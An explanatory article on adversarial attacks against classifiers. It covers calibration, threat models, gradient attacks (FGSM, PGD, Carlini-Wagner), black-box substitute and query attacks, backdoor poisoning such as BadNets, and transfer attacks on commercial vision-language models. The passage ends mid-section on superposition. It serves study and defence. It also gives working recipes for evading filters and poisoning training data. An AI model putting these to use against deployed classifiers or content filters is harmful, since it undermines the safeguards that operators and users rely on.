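# Adversarial attacks on classifiers: model confidence, input type and training-data quality

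## What are a classifier's confidence and an adversarial attack?

A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Classifiers can label an email as "spam" or "legitimate", a program file as "malicious" or "harmless", or the object in a photograph as one of a thousand kinds. A classifier usually also outputs a confidence, which is the probability it assigns to the predicted class. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The study of these attacks and the defences against them is called adversarial machine learning.

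Confidence matters because people and machines act on it. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its detection network has low confidence, and of a diagnostic system that should hand a doubtful case to a doctor. Such safeguards can catch an error made with 40% confidence, but an error made with 99% confidence would not trigger them.

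### From an input to a probability

A neural network takes in a photograph as a long list of pixel values, passes the list through layers of arithmetic, and ends with one number per class. These numbers are the logits. They can be positive or negative and of any size, so a further step, the softmax formula, turns them into probabilities. For K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

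pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and fox and the logits are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The classifier predicts "cat" with a confidence of 66.5%.

The ratio between two of these probabilities grows exponentially with the gap between their logits and depends on nothing else. A gap of 1 makes one class about 2.7 times as probable as another, and a gap of 5 makes it about 148 times as probable. Doubling the three logits to 4, 2 and 0 leaves the prediction at "cat" but raises the confidence to 86.7%. The probabilities always add up to 100% over the listed classes, so the classifier divides the full 100% among cat, dog and fox even when given a photograph of a bus.

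### Calibration

The softmax formula does not guarantee that a classifier is right 66.5% of the time when it reports 66.5% confidence. Calibration is how closely the reported confidence matches the share of predictions that are correct. In Guo and colleagues' example, 80 out of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8 should be correct.

The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

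ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. Sixty fall in a bin with an average confidence of 90%, but only 45 of them (75%) are right, a gap of 15 points. The other forty fall in a bin with an average confidence of 60%, and 26 of them (65%) are right, a gap of 5 points. The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points, or 0.11. Comparing average confidence over all 100 predictions (78%) with overall accuracy (71%) gives a gap of only 7 points, because the first bin's overconfidence and the second's underconfidence partly cancel. The ECE formula prevents this by taking the absolute value of each bin's gap.

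In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image network was more accurate than a 5-layer design from the 1990s but badly overconfident, while the older network's confidence roughly matched its accuracy. Their result concerns the networks of that time, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) re-examined the question with later model families. Both papers also study temperature scaling, a correction that rescales all the logits by a single number fitted on held-out data. It changes the confidence but not the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same.

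A low expected calibration error (ECE) offers limited protection against adversarial attacks. ECE is an average over inputs from the same source as the test set, and an attacker has no reason to draw inputs from that source. A classifier with an ECE of 1% may still assign 99% confidence to the wrong class on many inputs that do not appear in an ordinary test sample, and attackers look for these inputs.

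### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model misclassify it, without changing the input's true class. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the example of a panda picture that a network classifies correctly. Adding a little noise that humans cannot see makes the same network classify the picture as a wombat.

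The definition requires that the change leave the input's true class the same. If someone repaints a picture of a panda as a wombat, a classifier that labels it a wombat is correct. For pictures, researchers usually meet this condition by keeping the change too small to notice, but other inputs have their own conditions. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) point out in *Adversarial Classification* that a spammer will not rewrite an email so much that it no longer helps to sell the product. A malicious program must still do its damage after it is disguised, though its author may not care whether the disguise is visible.

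### Threat models

Calling a classifier "robust" means little without a threat model, which is the set of assumptions about the attacker. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field's first decade, defines its threat model by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

Take the goal first. A burglar who wants a face-recognition system to take him for anyone but himself needs an untargeted attack, which accepts any error. If he wants the system to take him for the bank manager, he needs a targeted attack, which aims at one particular wrong class and is normally harder. (Biggio and Roli prefer "error-generic" and "error-specific", since older security papers had already used "targeted" for attacks on a particular user or sample.)

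The attacker also has to decide how confident the wrong answer should be. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper that went online in 2017, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) observe that an input that barely crosses the boundary between two classes makes a weak attack, because the defender can stop it by moving the threshold slightly. A sensible attacker uses all of the permitted change to get a wrong answer with high confidence. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial changes must be as small as possible. They argue that a security test should look for the most confident error within a fixed limit on the change, although the smallest successful change is a good measure of a model's sensitivity.

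Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows and can access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, which measure how each output would change if each input value changed slightly. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the replies. Gray-box attacks lie in between; the attacker might know the type of model, for example, but not its weights. White-box access is a strong assumption, which testers make to find the worst case. Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone ever attacks with no knowledge of the system. Someone probing an animal classifier already knows that the inputs are pixels and that the training set contained pictures of animals. A service that returns confidence scores also gives an attacker more to work with than one that returns only the winning class.

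The last part is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Researchers write the budget as ε when they set it using a norm (a measure of size). The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, an attacker who shifts all 784 pixels by 0.1 makes an L-infinity change of 0.1 and an L2 change of 2.8. An attacker who turns one black pixel white makes a change of 1 under either norm. The single-pixel change is therefore larger under L-infinity but smaller under L2, so a classifier that withstands attacks within one kind of budget may fail under the other.

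Neither norm makes sense for every input. In experiments on PDF files, Biggio and colleagues instead counted the keywords the attacker added. They allowed only additions because removing content tends to corrupt the file.

Once testers have defined a threat model, they can report a few standard figures. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test inputs, and robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs altered by a stated attack within a stated budget. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the error the attacker wanted, and it depends heavily on which attempts the tester counts. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against an increasing budget instead of reporting it at a single budget. In their example of two hypothetical classifiers, the one with higher clean accuracy becomes less accurate than the other as the attack gets stronger.

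### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

The attacks described so far target a finished model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) also covers attacks during training. It is the current edition of a taxonomy published by the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and it sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's aims, capabilities and knowledge. Some of these attacks steal private information without causing misclassification. Of those that do cause errors, four matter most for a classifier and its data.

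| Attack | What the attacker controls | What goes wrong | Effect on clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Inputs to the finished model | The altered input gets a wrong class | None |
| Availability poisoning | Part of the training data | Errors on inputs of every kind | Usually a large drop |
| Targeted poisoning | Part of the training data | Errors on a few inputs chosen in advance | Little or none |
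| Backdoor poisoning | Part of the training data, and later inputs | Errors on inputs that contain the trigger | Little or none |

Evasion can be quite crude. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector that passed its uncertain cases to human analysts. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 of these cases, and the attackers had mostly used simple techniques such as cropping, masking or blurring an image. The count excludes any adversarial pages that the detector had confidently classified as legitimate.

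Poisoning attacks tamper with the training data. An attacker can use them to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In BadNets, the earliest example in the NIST taxonomy, Gu and colleagues (2017) added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they had chosen. The network learned to associate the patch with that class and then assigned any image containing the patch to it. Backdoors are the only attacks in the taxonomy that require control over both the training data and the inputs given to the trained model. The word "targeted" refers to the chosen inputs in "targeted poisoning", but to the chosen class in evasion.

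In clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies training examples but does not control their labels. Vassilev and colleagues give malware detection as the natural setting, since anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, where antivirus signatures or another outside method then assigns the label.

### Early history

Spam filters were the first classifiers on which researchers systematically studied adversarial attacks. By 2004 spammers were adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. Dalvi and colleagues modelled the contest as a game in which every feature the spammer changes counts against him, and assumed that each side knew the other's position. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped that assumption and showed how an attacker could learn enough about a linear filter, which adds up a weight for each word, to get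 past it. For some years researchers hoped that nonlinear models would be harder to evade, and in 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past one. Biggio and Roli later explained that this strategy was suited to linear classifiers, so the result was little guide to how the model would handle stronger attacks. Biggio and colleagues used the gradient to choose their changes and evaded nonlinear classifiers too, including neural networks; their linear classifier almost always failed after 5 to 10 changes to a file. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness while studying what image networks had learned. The smallest changes that altered a prediction were almost imperceptible, although the researchers had expected objects or backgrounds to change visibly. The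 altered images often fooled other networks too, including some with different training data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) took this as a sign that even classifiers with excellent test results had not learned the concepts that determine the right answer.

### Data quality and the two routes

If a classifier has learned the wrong thing, its training data is a likely cause. The quality of a training set depends on whether its labels are correct, whether its examples resemble the inputs the model will receive in use, whether they cover the range of cases, and whether their origins can be traced. Researchers measure these properties in different ways, and a training set can score well on one and badly on another.

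Most measures of training-data quality are averages, so they can miss a small number of errors chosen by an attacker. For example, a set of 100,000 road-sign photographs with 1,000 wrong labels scattered at random has a label accuracy of 99%. A second set of the same size has only 100 wrong labels, for an accuracy of 99.9%, but all 100 label a stop sign with a yellow sticker as "speed limit". The second set is better by this measure, yet its errors all train the model to make the same mistake, whereas the model learns little that is consistent from the random errors in the first. If the attacker had used a clean-label method, label accuracy would have been 100% and would not have revealed the attack.

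An attacker can therefore cause a wrong answer by changing either the input or the training set. Changing the input takes new work for each thing the attacker wants misread, but it is possible even when the training data is flawless. When changing the training set, the attacker does most of the work once, before the model exists, and the effect lasts until someone retrains the model without the planted examples. Better data can clearly help against this second kind of attack, at least if "better" includes finding those examples. It is much less clear how better data would help against an attacker who changes only the input, because the training set then contains no planted examples to remove.

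## How is an input built that makes a classifier wrong and confident?

Training a classifier and attacking it use the same calculation, which starts from the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on an example. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, L = −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives to the correct class y. If the correct class gets 88%, the loss is 0.13, and if it gets 5%, the loss is 3.0. A developer trains the model by adjusting its weights to lower the loss on fixed examples, while an attacker with white-box access keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss.

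### A linear example

Suppose a linear classifier tells cats from dogs using 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1. It multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05 and adds up the results to get z, the logit for "cat" minus the logit for "dog". A positive z means "cat", and the probability of "cat" is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). A photograph of a cat gives z = 2, so the classifier answers "cat" with 88% confidence.

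The attacker may move each value by 0.01. He lowers the values that have positive weights and raises those that have negative weights. Each change takes only 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 off the logit, but there are 10,000 of them:

10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5

The logit falls from 2 to −3, and the classifier labels the image "dog" with 95% confidence. The attacker changed no pixel by more than 1% of the brightness range. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the logit by about 0.05 and the confidence by half a percentage point.

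### The fast gradient sign method

In a deep network the attacker cannot read the right directions off the weights, but he can get them from the gradient. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argued that deep networks behave enough like linear models for a single step to work, and introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attacker supplies an image x, its correct label y and a budget ε. One backward pass through the network produces ∇ₓL, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which has one entry per pixel. The sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1. The attacker then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss and clips any value that leaves the valid range. For a linear classifier, this is the best possible attack within an L-infinity budget. On a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from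 7s, the attack with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

A targeted attack uses the loss for the class the attacker wants, t, and moves downhill instead of uphill:

x′ = x − ε × sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) presents the two formulas together. The choice of loss affects the classifier's confidence as well as the class it predicts. Raising −ln p_y only lowers the probability of the correct class. In a classifier for cats, dogs and foxes, an attacker could lower "cat" to 1% and leave "dog" at 50% and "fox" at 49%, making the classifier wrong but not confident. Lowering −ln p_t raises the probability of the target class, so a very low targeted loss always means a confident error.

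The best-known example is a photograph of a panda from a 2014 paper. GoogLeNet, an image network, classified the original as "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step with ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record, it classified the altered image as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. This is a single example, and the averages in the same paper are better evidence. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% on its errors. A simpler classifier failed more often (99.9%) but less confidently (79.3%). An ε of 0.25 is far larger than the one used on the panda, though people can still read the digits.

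FGSM often fails because the gradient describes the loss only near the original image. If the loss curves, a full step in the initial direction can overshoot or miss the target class. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) gave each image a random target class and searched for the smallest ε that worked. FGSM reached the target for 42% of MNIST images, 51% of images from CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and only 2% of images from ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. A version that took many small steps succeeded for 100% of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and 99% of ImageNet images.

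### Projected gradient descent

The many-step method is now usually called projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it a standard test:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The attacker supplies the same things as for FGSM, plus a step size α and a number of steps. He starts from a random point within the budget and recomputes the gradient at every step. The projection Π brings the image back within the budget whenever a step leaves it. For an L-infinity budget, the projection clips each pixel value. If a pixel value is 100 in the original image, on the 0–255 scale, and ε is 8, it must stay between 92 and 108, so a step to 109 becomes 108. A targeted version subtracts the gradient of L(xₜ, t), as in FGSM.

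PGD can continue after the label changes. The attacker can use all the steps to raise the loss and then keep the image with the highest loss.

Mądry and colleagues compared the methods on a CIFAR-10 network they had trained to resist attacks. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. With a budget of 8 out of 255, accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would have overestimated the network's robust accuracy by at least ten points.

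PGD can get stuck at a point where no small change raises the loss, even though an input with a higher loss exists elsewhere within the budget. To see how serious this was, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points with very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

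The conjecture does not cover attacks that work without gradients. Some models have gradients that are close to zero or point in unhelpful directions, which is called gradient masking, and PGD then fails even though adversarial examples exist. This happened with the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against L-infinity changes, which also appeared to resist L2 changes. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, tested it with an L2 budget of 2.5. Its accuracy was 69.2% under one run of PGD, 36.0% under PGD with 100 restarts, and 2.4% under their own attack, which uses no gradients. A low success rate for PGD is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless a different kind of attack also fails.

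### The Carlini and Wagner attack

PGD fixes the size of the change and looks for the worst error. Carlini and Wagner reversed the problem by fixing the error they wanted and looking for the smallest change that produced it. Their L2 attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c × f(x′)

where

f(x′) = max(max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ)

Z is the logits, t is the target class and κ (kappa) is a margin that the attacker chooses. The first term is the squared size of the change. The second term depends on f, which is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, and which cannot fall below −κ. If the logits for cat, dog and fox are 2, 1 and 0 and the target is "dog", f is 2 − 1 = 1. If the attacker changes the logits to 0, 5 and 0, f is −5. With κ = 5, f cannot fall any further, so the optimiser then only makes the change smaller.

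The computation has two loops. The inner loop uses gradient descent to adjust a new variable w, where x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1). Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixels stay between 0 and 1 without clipping. The outer loop searches for a constant c that is large enough for the image to reach the target class, but not so large that the image changes more than it needs to. The output is the closest image found that meets the requested margin.

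Basing f on logits rather than probabilities makes it easier to optimise. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f, including one based on the target's probability. When that probability is nearly zero, small changes to the image barely affect it, so c had to average about a million before the optimiser changed the image at all. Once the probability began to rise, the same c made the optimiser take overly greedy steps.

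The attacker can require a confident error by setting a positive margin κ. With κ = 0, the attack can stop where the target class ties with the next class. A positive κ makes the target at least exp(κ) times as probable as any other class. With K classes, the target's confidence is therefore at least 1 / (1 + (K − 1) × exp(−κ)), the value it takes in the worst case, when all the other classes tie for second place.

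| Margin κ | Minimum confidence, 2 classes | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.3% | 12.9% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95.7% |

A larger margin usually needs a larger change. In the linear example, changing each input by 0.004 brings the logit to zero and the confidence to 50%. A change of 0.01 raises confidence in the wrong class to 95%, and a change of 0.014 gives a margin of 5 and 99.3% confidence.

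Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) designed *DeepFool* to measure how small a change could fool a network. The method treats the network as linear around the current image, calculates the shortest step to the nearest boundary, takes it, and repeats. According to *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the search stops as soon as the label changes. This suits the measurement, but DeepFool has no setting like κ to make the wrong answer more confident, so the two leading classes end up almost equally probable. A confidence threshold of 90% would therefore reject the image, but could miss one made with κ = 10.

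Carlini and Wagner tested their attacks on ordinary MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and reached every target label they tried. On ImageNet, their L-infinity attack could produce any chosen label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel. They also broke defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Distillation made the logits so large that the gradients of the probabilities usually rounded to zero, which stopped the older attacks without removing the adversarial examples.

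The L2 attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than its predecessors, though no attack took more than a few minutes per image. It can also get stuck in a poor solution, so the attacker may need to try several starting points. It minimises the change to the input without capping it, so the change may exceed a given limit. Values of κ, the logit margin, are not comparable between networks, because a margin of 10 means much less in a network whose logits are 100 times larger.

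### Attacks through a substitute model

All the methods so far need the classifier's gradients, but companies that offer classifiers online do not reveal them. An attacker can instead build an adversarial example on their own model and send it to the target. This works when the example transfers, meaning that it also fools the target.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to build the substitute without the target's training data or confidence scores:

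1. The attacker collects a few suitable inputs, such as ten pictures of each handwritten digit.
2. He sends them to the target and records the labels it returns.
3. He trains his own network on these labels.
4. He uses the substitute's gradients to move each input in a direction in which its output changes quickly, and adds the new inputs to the collection.
5. He goes back to step 2, and after several rounds attacks the finished substitute with a method such as FGSM.

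The collection doubles each round, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds. The fourth step concentrates the queries where they most help the substitute learn the target's boundaries. When the researchers used random noise as inputs instead, the substitute did not learn. They tested the method on classifiers that three online services had trained for them. The targets misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples at MetaMind, 88.94% at Google and 96.19% at Amazon.

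Adversarial examples transfer to the target model more often when the substitute misclassifies them with high confidence. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data and built examples on one of them. The share that also fooled the other rose steadily as κ, the logit margin required for the wrong class, increased from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. An example that barely crosses the substitute's decision boundary may still be on the correct side of the target's, because the two boundaries differ slightly.

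However, the substitute has to resemble the target. Mądry and colleagues used 7-step PGD to attack a robust CIFAR-10 network that was 87.3% accurate on unaltered images. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% when they used the network's own gradients, to 64.2% when they used those of a separately trained robust copy, and only to 86.0% when the copy had ordinary training.

Transfer still works against commercial models in 2026, but success depends heavily on the model and the task. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports attacks built with the open image-and-text model ALBEF. The researchers altered a photograph and its caption and asked the target model whether the two matched, which makes the task a two-class decision. An existing attack, SGA, succeeded on 69.0% of pairs with GPT-4.1 Nano and 68.6% with GPT-4.1 Mini, but on only 32.9% with GPT-5 Nano and 47.4% with GPT-5 Mini. The attack succeeded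 less often on the newer generation, but all four models are lightweight, so the results are weak evidence about the largest ones.

Attackers can improve transfer by building each example against several substitutes at once and by randomly varying the image while they optimise it. An example built this way is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one network. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found plain transfer less effective against closed commercial models and used both techniques to attack GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog and an altered picture of a pizza in terms of elephants. The researchers chose these illustrations, so the results show that such errors are possible but not how common they are. The free-text descriptions also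 come without a class probability, so they cannot show whether the models were confident.

The same attack can succeed far more often on one model than on another, so its success rate on one is a poor guide to the risk for the other. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports targeted success above 45% on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger budgets tested, but only about 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision at every budget.

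### Attacks through queries

An attacker can also search for an adversarial example by querying the target directly, without a substitute model. The difficulty depends on whether the target returns probabilities, which score-based attacks use, or only the predicted label, which decision-based attacks rely on.

Square Attack is a score-based method that needs no gradient, only repeated guesses. It tries to reduce the margin

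f_y(x′) − max over k ≠ y of f_k(x′)

where f_k is the score for class k and y is the correct class. The attacker starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, in colours shifted by +ε or −ε. He then changes the shift inside a randomly placed square and queries the model. If the margin has fallen he keeps the change, and otherwise he discards it. The squares shrink as the search goes on. The shape matters because many image networks process small patches of neighbouring pixels. On one ImageNet network, the full method averaged 73 queries, compared with 401 when the attacker scattered the same number of changes across the image with independent signs.

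Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the attack on three ImageNet networks with ε = 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries per image, counting any wrong class as a success. The attack averaged 197, 73 and 31 queries on the three networks, with medians of 24, 11 and 1. The median of 1 means that the starting stripes were enough in at least half of the successful attacks on the third network. The attack failed on at most 0.3% of images. With an L2 budget of 5, it needed more queries, averaging 1,100, 616 and 377.

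These query counts are for causing any error, even one made with low confidence. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) gives the usual criterion, which is that a score-based attack succeeds once the margin turns negative. An attacker who wants 95% confidence has to continue past that point and will need more queries. The service reports the confidence after each query, so he knows when he has reached 95%.

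A decision-based attacker, who sees only the predicted label, learns much less than a score-based attacker, who also sees the confidence. If a change lowers the confidence in "cat" from 88% to 86%, the score-based attacker learns that it was in the right direction, while the decision-based attacker sees "cat" both times. Labels become informative only near the decision boundary, where a tiny change can flip them.

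Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, built a decision-based method around this fact. The attacker starts with an image that the target already assigns to the wrong class. He mixes it with the original in different proportions until he finds the point where the label flips. From there he tries many small random changes, u₁ to u_B, and estimates the gradient direction as

(1/B) × Σ φ(x + δu_b) × u_b

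Here δ is the size of the trial changes, and φ is +1 if the label is still wrong and −1 if it is correct. The average adds the changes that keep the label wrong and subtracts the others. The attacker steps in the estimated direction, mixes in more of the original until he is back at the boundary, and repeats. Each round brings the image closer to the original but ends at the boundary, so the confidence stays low by design. He could push the image further into the wrong class, but he could not tell from the labels how confident the classifier had become.

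*Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence against score-based attacks, states that an attack needs dozens of queries with scores and thousands with only labels. The figure of "dozens" applies to untargeted attacks and fits Square Attack's median counts from 2019 better than its averages. The gap suggests that hiding the scores multiplies the number of queries needed by perhaps a hundred. That many queries may still be practical. Chen and colleagues noted that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time, a rate at which 5,000 queries take less than three minutes.

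A service can also look for long runs of nearly identical inputs, so more queries can raise the risk of detection as well as the expense. Some queries may be riskier than others. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter, for instance, might lose his account after a few blocked uploads, while accepted uploads attract no attention. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) points out that existing decision-based attacks weight all queries equally, and develops attacks for cases where some queries are worse for the attacker than others. For the uploader, the total number of queries is a poor measure of difficulty, since an attack with more queries but fewer blocked ones could be safer.

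## Why do small changes work, and why does confidence stay high?

Much the same attacks work against linear spam filters, deep image networks and commercial services, so the weakness is unlikely to be specific to one design. A good explanation has to account for why a tiny change is enough and why the same altered input often fools models trained on different data. The models' high confidence in their wrong answers has partly separate causes.

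### Near-linear behaviour in many dimensions

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposed that deep networks are vulnerable to small changes because they are too linear. An earlier guess was that they are so nonlinear that small pockets of wrong answers lie scattered among the right ones. If a linear unit has n inputs and an average weight size of m, an attacker who changes each input by ε can shift its output by εmn. This shift grows with n, even though each input still changes by only ε. This is how changes of 1% per pixel changed the answer of the linear cat-and-dog classifier in the previous section. Designers of deep networks favour components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train.

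Several of the paper's experiments support the linear explanation. When the researchers moved an image of a handwritten 4 along the FGSM direction, the logits changed nearly linearly with ε, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. The errors therefore fill broad regions, not isolated pockets. An ensemble of twelve networks still misclassified 91.1% of the examples built against it, even though averaging should cancel out the quirks of individual networks. If the linear explanation is correct, different models should also make the same mistakes. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The figure was only 54.3% for the deep network and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs near certain stored points.

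Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, repeat Tanay and Griffin's objection that a unit's output on ordinary inputs also grows with n, so the attacker's shift need not grow relative to that output. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity directly. Most image networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each. The paper found that an image and its FGSM version lay in different regions, whereas they would lie in the same one if the linear explanation held literally. The path between them was also more nonlinear than a path in a random direction.

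This result rules out exact linearity, but the network could still be approximately linear, since a path can cross many boundaries and bend only slightly at each. The approximation is often rough, which is why a single FGSM step often fails where many small steps succeed. Linearity also doesn't explain why a network becomes sensitive to some directions and not others.

### Predictive but fragile features

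Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the sensitivity to the training data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

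E stands for the average over the data. A feature is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every input:

E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose a feature scores 0.3 on the first formula, and an attacker can lower that by 0.5 on every input. Its score on the second formula is then −0.2, so it points to the wrong class. The feature is useful but non-robust (fragile). Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, including fragile ones.

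An invented example shows how a good classifier can come to depend on a fragile feature. Suppose it sees only two readings of an animal, ear shape and fur texture. Ear shape averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. Fur texture averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05, so the two classes barely overlap. If cats and dogs are equally common and the readings are independent and normally distributed within each class, the best possible classifier is

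z = 2 × ear + 80 × fur

where z is the logit for "cat" minus the logit for "dog". This classifier is right 98.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for one that uses ear shape alone. A typical cat gives z = 2 + 8 = 10. An attacker who lowers its fur reading by 0.2 brings z down to −6, and the classifier answers "dog" with 99.8% confidence. The same change to the ear reading would have lowered z by only 0.4. Ilyas and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for normally distributed data. The vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the distances that matter in the data and the distance that limits the attacker.

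Their best-known experiment tests whether real image collections contain fragile features that are useful by themselves:

1. The researchers take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat".
2. They alter the image slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat. People still see a dog.
3. They label the altered image "cat" and treat the rest of the training set in the same way.
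4. They train a new network on these images and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

To a person, almost every label in the altered sets looks wrong, yet the networks did far better than the 10% that guessing would give on CIFAR-10. The most striking result is in the bottom row, for the fixed version. There, every dog might be labeled "cat" and every cat "ship", so a network that learned from the visible animals would call ordinary dogs cats and score close to zero. Gabriel Goh found that the alterations in the random version also slightly change the robust features, and that a network can get a small amount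 of accuracy from this. That can't explain the result for the fixed version, where the robust features are matched with the wrong class and relying on them would lower the score.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, trying to remove the fragile features. They took a network that had been trained on freshly attacked images, a method called adversarial training, and built a new training set containing mainly the features that this network used. A second network, trained on that set in the ordinary way, was fairly robust on the original test images. When they built the set from an ordinary network instead, the second network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Vulnerability is therefore partly a property of the dataset, and it can arise even when the labels are correct, because fragile features can predict correct labels.

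Fragile features also help explain transfer, because networks that learn from similar data are likely to pick up the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images, which they had made with a network called ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

It is less clear how fragile features relate to the features people recognise. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile features respond to small parts of visible features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless patterns in the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful fragile features are in general. It argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

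Fragile features do not account for every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran built examples that exploit no such features, and that a new network cannot learn to classify from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning weaknesses in one particular set of weights.

### Superposition

A related line of work looks at how networks store features. A layer with d dimensions has room for only d features at right angles to one another, but it can hold many more if their directions overlap. This packing is called superposition, and its cost is interference. If a layer's activity is a sum of features with strengths aᵢ along directions vᵢ of length 1, then reading off feature j gives

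aⱼ + Σ aᵢ × (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

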